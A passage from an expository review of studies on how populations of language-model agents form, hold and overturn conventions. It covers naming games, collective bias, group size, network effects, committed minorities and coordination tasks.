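where T is a setting known as the temperature. This is the logit formula, with scores in place of payoffs and T in place of the noise level. Halving the temperature squares the odds. For example, a model that picks one of two names 90 percent of the time at T = 1 picks it 98.8 percent of the time at T = 0.5. The resemblance to logit choice is only formal, though, because nothing guarantees that options with higher payoffs get higher scores.

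Other noise comes from outside the model. The experimenter's program matches agents at random, so identical agents soon have different histories. The prompt usually contains only the last few interactions, so an agent may respond to an unrepresentative sample, as in Young's model. Irrelevant details, such as the order of the options in the prompt, can also affect the choice. Experimenters usually randomise this order, which prevents a steady bias but adds noise.

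Details of the prompt may affect an agent's choice more than the random draw does. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), each agent sees a list of all the other agents, each with a random name and one of two opinions, and replies with the opinion it wants to support. The agents' tendency to join the majority hardly changed when the researchers raised the temperature from 0.2 to 1. If the random draw had been the main source of noise, an agent that joined the majority 99.3 percent of the time at 0.2 would have done so only 73 percent of the time at 1. Much of the variation therefore probably came from differences between the lists.

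### Conventions in the naming game

Most of the experiments use the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list and succeed if the names match. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) gave both agents 100 points for a match and took away 50 for a mismatch. Each agent's prompt listed its last five interactions, but the agent was not told that it belonged to a population. All names have the same payoffs, so any of them can be a population's convention, and none is risk-dominant.

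Flint Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 agents with ten letters as the possible names. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet from Anthropic and Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 from Meta, all at a temperature of 0.5. Groups of every model came to agree on one letter. All but the Llama 2 groups did so within about 15 population rounds, each with as many meetings as there are agents.

If chance alone decided the winner, every letter would win about equally often. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested this with only two letters, Q and M. Agents with empty memories showed no significant preference in any of the four models, yet M won all 40 runs with Llama 3, all 40 with Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 with Llama 2 and 26 of 40 with Claude. The researchers call this collective bias.

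They traced the bias in Llama 3.1 to the way agents respond to their histories. After one successful meeting, an agent almost always repeats its letter, and after one failure it almost always switches. With no more history than this, it treats the two letters about equally. But an agent that has played M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M picks M next 85 percent of the time, while an agent with the mirror-image history picks Q only 45 percent of the time. Later partners respond to the extra M's, so the imbalance grows. Testing single agents without a history would not reveal this bias.

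### Chance and bias in groups of different sizes

Chance alone can also produce agreement. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) studied a naming game without points, in which a speaker names an object and only the listener adds the exchange to its memory. Tanaka calls the result "memetic drift", by analogy with neutral drift.

In Tanaka's mathematical model, each agent has a probability for every label. The speaker draws one label at random from its probabilities, and the listener moves its own probabilities a fraction α of the way towards that label. The listener is then more likely to use that label when it speaks, so the effect of the random draw passes to other agents. If speakers could transmit their full probabilities instead, a population that began undecided would stay undecided.

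One message moves the population's average by roughly α/N, where N is the number of agents. These moves are in random directions, so their squares add up, each about α²/N², and the average moves far only after about N²/α² messages. A group ten times as large needs 100 times as many messages, or ten times as many per agent, the same growth as under neutral drift. If speakers send m labels at a time, each message is a better sample, so agreement takes m times as many messages.

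In experiments with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5, growth was close to the predicted N² scaling. With GPT-4o, Tanaka also confirmed that the initial drift slows in proportion to m.

A slight bias in what speakers say hardly matters in a small group but decides the outcome in a large one. If the bias multiplies the odds of one of two labels by e^h, that label wins with a probability of about

1 / (1 + exp(−mNh/α)).

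This is again a logit curve, with mN/α in place of β. Suppose h = 0.01, so that an undecided speaker picks the favoured label 50.25 percent of the time. With α = 0.5 and one label per message (m = 1), that label wins 54 percent of the time among N = 8 agents, 88 percent among 100 and practically always among 800. In Tanaka's experiments with GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat", the winner varied from run to run among 8 agents, while "Cat" won consistently among 800.

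*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect in the game with points. With two words to choose from, an agent that remembers up to five interactions can have 1,365 different memories. For each memory, the researchers extracted the probability of each choice from four models: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and QwQ-32B from the Qwen family. They could then simulate very large populations without running the models again.

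The experiments used eleven pairs of words, such as "tall" and "short". Above a certain group size, the same word in a pair won every run that reached agreement. This size ranged from 2 agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for QwQ with "Black" and "White". A few early matches can settle the outcome in a small group, but in a large group they average out and the population follows a predictable path from its starting point. For two of the word pairs, large Llama 3.1 populations never agreed and kept using both words.

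Drift fits Tanaka's game better than the game with points. Under drift, the number of population rounds needed for agreement grows in proportion to group size, but Flint Ashery and colleagues found that groups of up to 200 agents took about as many rounds as smaller ones. Their agents tended to keep names that had just succeeded and drop those that had failed. Unlike pure drift, this pulls a population towards the more common name.

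### Memory and networks

A longer memory gives an agent a larger sample of others' choices, but some of those choices are out of date. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied the memory of 16 agents that used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each agent had three neighbours and chose among ten letters. They ran 432 games of 1,600 meetings each on eight networks. Four were decentralised, with short paths between agents and little clustering, and the other four were more centralised or clustered.

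| Network | Interactions remembered | Successful meetings at the end | Meetings until the number of letters in use settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 2 | 99.6% | 419 |
| Decentralised | 10 | 85.2% | 615 |
| Centralised or clustered | 2 | 94.2% | 926 |
| Centralised or clustered | 10 | 89.1% | 190 |

The agents in the last row settled quickly, but different clusters adopted different letters and kept them, as clusters of computer users can. Agents that linked separate parts of a network were less successful because their neighbours used conflicting letters. A longer memory made this worse.

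The network connecting agents can also change which convention wins. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 to 100,000 agents using the choice probabilities that Flint and colleagues had extracted. With GPT-4o, "tall" won at least 99.5 percent of runs when any two agents could meet, but "short" won at least 94.5 percent when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. Agreement usually took longer on the sparse network, up to 12 times as long with QwQ.

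For Llama 3.1 and the words "young" and "old", however, the sparse network made agreement possible. Populations always agreed when each agent had four fixed neighbours, but fully mixed populations of 1,000 or more never did. When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours before every meeting, the populations no longer agreed. The agents therefore needed to meet the same neighbours repeatedly, not just have few of them.

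### How large a committed minority has to be

Flint Ashery and colleagues also measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn a convention. They filled every agent's memory with meetings in which both agents had successfully matched on one letter, then added agents that always played the other letter. The favoured letter was M, which had won most of the earlier runs.

| Model | Group size | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
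|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The figure for Claude is close to the quarter that Centola and colleagues found in groups of people, and to the 17 percent in the earlier example of people who sample five choices. Llama 2 populations were much harder to switch, so their agents seem to have kept to an established name even when recent meetings favoured the other. But for every model except Llama 3, the researchers counted a switch only if it happened within 30 population rounds, so smaller minorities might have succeeded later.

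The positions of committed agents in a network can matter more than their number. Passaro and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on a network in which a few agents, called hubs, had many more links than the rest. The median minority needed to switch the population was 3 percent if the committed agents were hubs, 16 percent if they were placed at random and 35 percent if they had the fewest links. Agents took part in meetings in proportion to their number of links, so committed hubs exposed others to the alternative more often.

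In fully mixed populations, each model's median requirement for overturning the favoured word ranged from 17 percent (GPT-4o) to 44 percent (QwQ), and for overturning the other word from 0.2 percent (Llama 3.1) to 26 percent (Phi-4). Limiting each agent to four neighbours lowered the requirement for overturning the favoured word from 29 to 13 percent for Phi-4, but raised it from 24 to 31 percent for Llama 3.1. A test on a fully mixed population can therefore overstate or understate how stable a convention would be on a network.

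### Whether a convention has changed without outside pressure

The zero in the table means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q without any committed agents. When Flint Ashery and colleagues started a population with only Q in its agents' memories, it switched to M immediately. In three to ten runs per model, the other three models stayed on whichever letter they started with, and Llama 3.1 stayed on M. Passaro and colleagues found two more such cases with Llama 3.1. Populations that started on "short" abandoned it on every kind of network, and those that started on "her" abandoned it on every kind except the fully mixed one.

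These switches are spontaneous in that the agents' own errors caused them. The researchers did not change the payoffs or plant a minority, and an agent that abandons Q while everyone else keeps it loses points. However, the researchers had written the original convention into the agents' memories. When Llama 3.1 populations started with empty memories, none of the 40 runs ended on Q.

Flint and colleagues also calculated whether small departures from agreement grow or shrink in a very large population. Agreement on the less favoured word was often unstable, which means roughly that each departure leads to more than one further departure on average. Departures then multiply however large the population is, so the switches did not depend on a rare coincidence of errors. This resembles the fast takeovers that Kreindler and Young studied.

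Agents' error rates can differ greatly between two conventions. A Llama 3.1 agent that remembers two successful meetings on M picks Q about 0.1 percent of the time, while one that remembers two successful meetings on Q picks M about 1.1 percent of the time. The two conventions have equal payoffs, so the difference comes from the labels alone. Bergin and Lipman warned about such state-dependent errors, though they did not have this cause in mind.

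Leaving M would be far harder. If each of 24 agents erred independently 0.1 percent of the time, the chance that ten erred together would be about 2 in 10^24. Agents remember departures for several meetings, so the wait could be much shorter than this figure implies, but it would probably still be longer than any experiment.

None of these studies reports a population that formed a convention by itself, kept it for a long time and then abandoned it without outside pressure. Many of the simulations could not have shown this. Flint and colleagues, for instance, ended runs when at least 98 percent of recent meetings had succeeded. A better test would use a small group and two names that are about equally hard to overturn, as Q and M were for Claude, and continue long after the agents agree.

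### Constant changes in a number task

Language models do not always keep to a choice as reliably as they do in the naming game. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compared language models with people in a task like Riedl's, in which the players' numbers have to add up to a hidden target. A group has up to 15 rounds, and after each one the players learn either the direction of the error or its exact size.

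The researchers formed groups of language models that matched the sizes of 18 human groups, which had 2 to 17 members. They tested two versions of DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In groups of two or three that learned the exact error, people needed 4.3 rounds on average, while the models needed between 5.0 and 11.3. People also improved more reliably from game to game.

People and models differed most clearly in how often they changed their numbers. People made fewer changes as they approached the target, especially in medium and large groups, while the models kept changing their numbers at a high rate until the end. When they knew the exact error, 4 percent of people in small groups, 12 percent in medium groups and 19 percent in large groups kept the same number for a whole game, but no model did so in any condition.

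The models also overcorrected. On average, the human groups corrected about 77 percent of the previous error, and the model groups corrected about 139 percent. If a group's sum was 100 too low, at these rates a human group would still be 23 too low on the next round, and a model group would be 39 too high. A group can avoid overshooting if some members repeat their previous choice and leave the correction to the others.

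Feedback seems a more likely cause of the frequent switching than random sampling, since changing the temperature had little effect on performance. In the naming game, agents often succeed and then repeat their choice, whereas in the number task every round before the last is a failure, so an agent that responds to failure by changing its answer will keep changing it. Maini and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, by rewarding it for keeping its number when it gave a coherent reason, and it then kept its number more often.

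### Corrupted messages in a stag hunt

Errors can also occur after an agent has chosen. In a stag hunt, each player can either catch a hare alone or hunt a stag, which succeeds only if enough others join in. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) ran such games with seven models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.2, in *Be Careful Who You Trust*. In their main setting, five agents announced their choices in turn. An agent that chose hare always scored 2, while one that chose stag scored 4 if at least three agents chose stag and 0 otherwise.

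A program reversed the choices of some agents after they had made them. Each reversed choice appeared in the public record with a new justification and counted towards the result. The stag hunt succeeded in 97 percent of rounds when one of the five agents was altered in this way, and in 12 percent when four were.

The reversals themselves caused most of this drop. If all five agents choose stag and the program reverses four of those choices, only one stag choice remains. Based on the agents' original choices, 78 percent of the rounds with four reversals would have succeeded. The other agents chose stag less often as reversals became more common, but the false reports did not cause a general move to hare.

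The design made such a move unlikely. If each of the other four agents is equally likely to choose stag or hare, stag yields 2.75 on average and hare yields 2, so stag was both risk-dominant and payoff-dominant in this setting. The games also lasted at most four rounds, which left little time for one agent's response to influence another's.

The agents took the public reports into account. In a statistical model, an agent was about 50 percentage points more likely to choose stag if all the earlier reports were stag than if none were. Liu and colleagues also compared the choices with a simple rule, under which an agent picks stag if the share of stag reports is high enough to make stag the better choice. That threshold is about 39 percent in the main setting. Across all settings, the rule matched 83 percent of choices, but only about 62 percent for the smallest Llama model.

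### How well logit choice describes the agents

De Marzo and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for logit choice. Let m be the share of agents with the first opinion minus the share with the second. In nine of the ten models they tested, the probability of choosing the first opinion roughly followed

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1] = 1 / (1 + exp(−2βm)).

This is the earlier logit curve for two equally good strategies, with β half as large, so conventions disappear at β = 1 instead of 2. For most models, β fell as groups grew. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that full agreement becomes very unlikely above about 30 agents for Llama 3, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents.

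*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the measurements with six models and gives a different reason for the limit. When three quarters of the agents held one opinion, the models always chose it, whatever the size of the group. They had trouble only with narrow majorities in long lists. By contrast, a logit agent with β = 1 would join a three-quarters majority only 73 percent of the time. A curve fitted to responses to narrow majorities can therefore greatly overestimate errors near a convention, which are the errors that matter for how long the convention lasts.

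Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared two versions of logit choice in the naming game. In one, an agent values a letter by how often its recent partners chose it, and in the other by the points the letter has earned it. The first version fitted better for every memory length, which makes the agents similar to those in Young's adaptive play.

The central claim of logit choice, that errors are rarer when they lose more payoff, is untested in these populations because the naming games with points all used the same payoffs, 100 and −50, and Liu and colleagues also kept theirs fixed. Logit choice based only on payoffs and partners' past choices gives two names with the same record the same probability. The collective biases show that language models often favor one such name over another, so a realistic model would need a separate bias for each name that varies with the agent's history.

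Most of the models in these studies are also old. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, and even Passaro and colleagues' simulations, published in October 2026, use choice probabilities from models of that generation. In De Marzo and colleagues' tests, more capable models generally followed majorities more reliably, so newer models may make fewer errors and keep their conventions longer. The biases of newer models are harder to predict. When agents chose between "her" and "his", populations of QwQ and Phi-4 agreed on "her" and those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 agreed on "his", although single agents of all four models had nearly the same initial preference.
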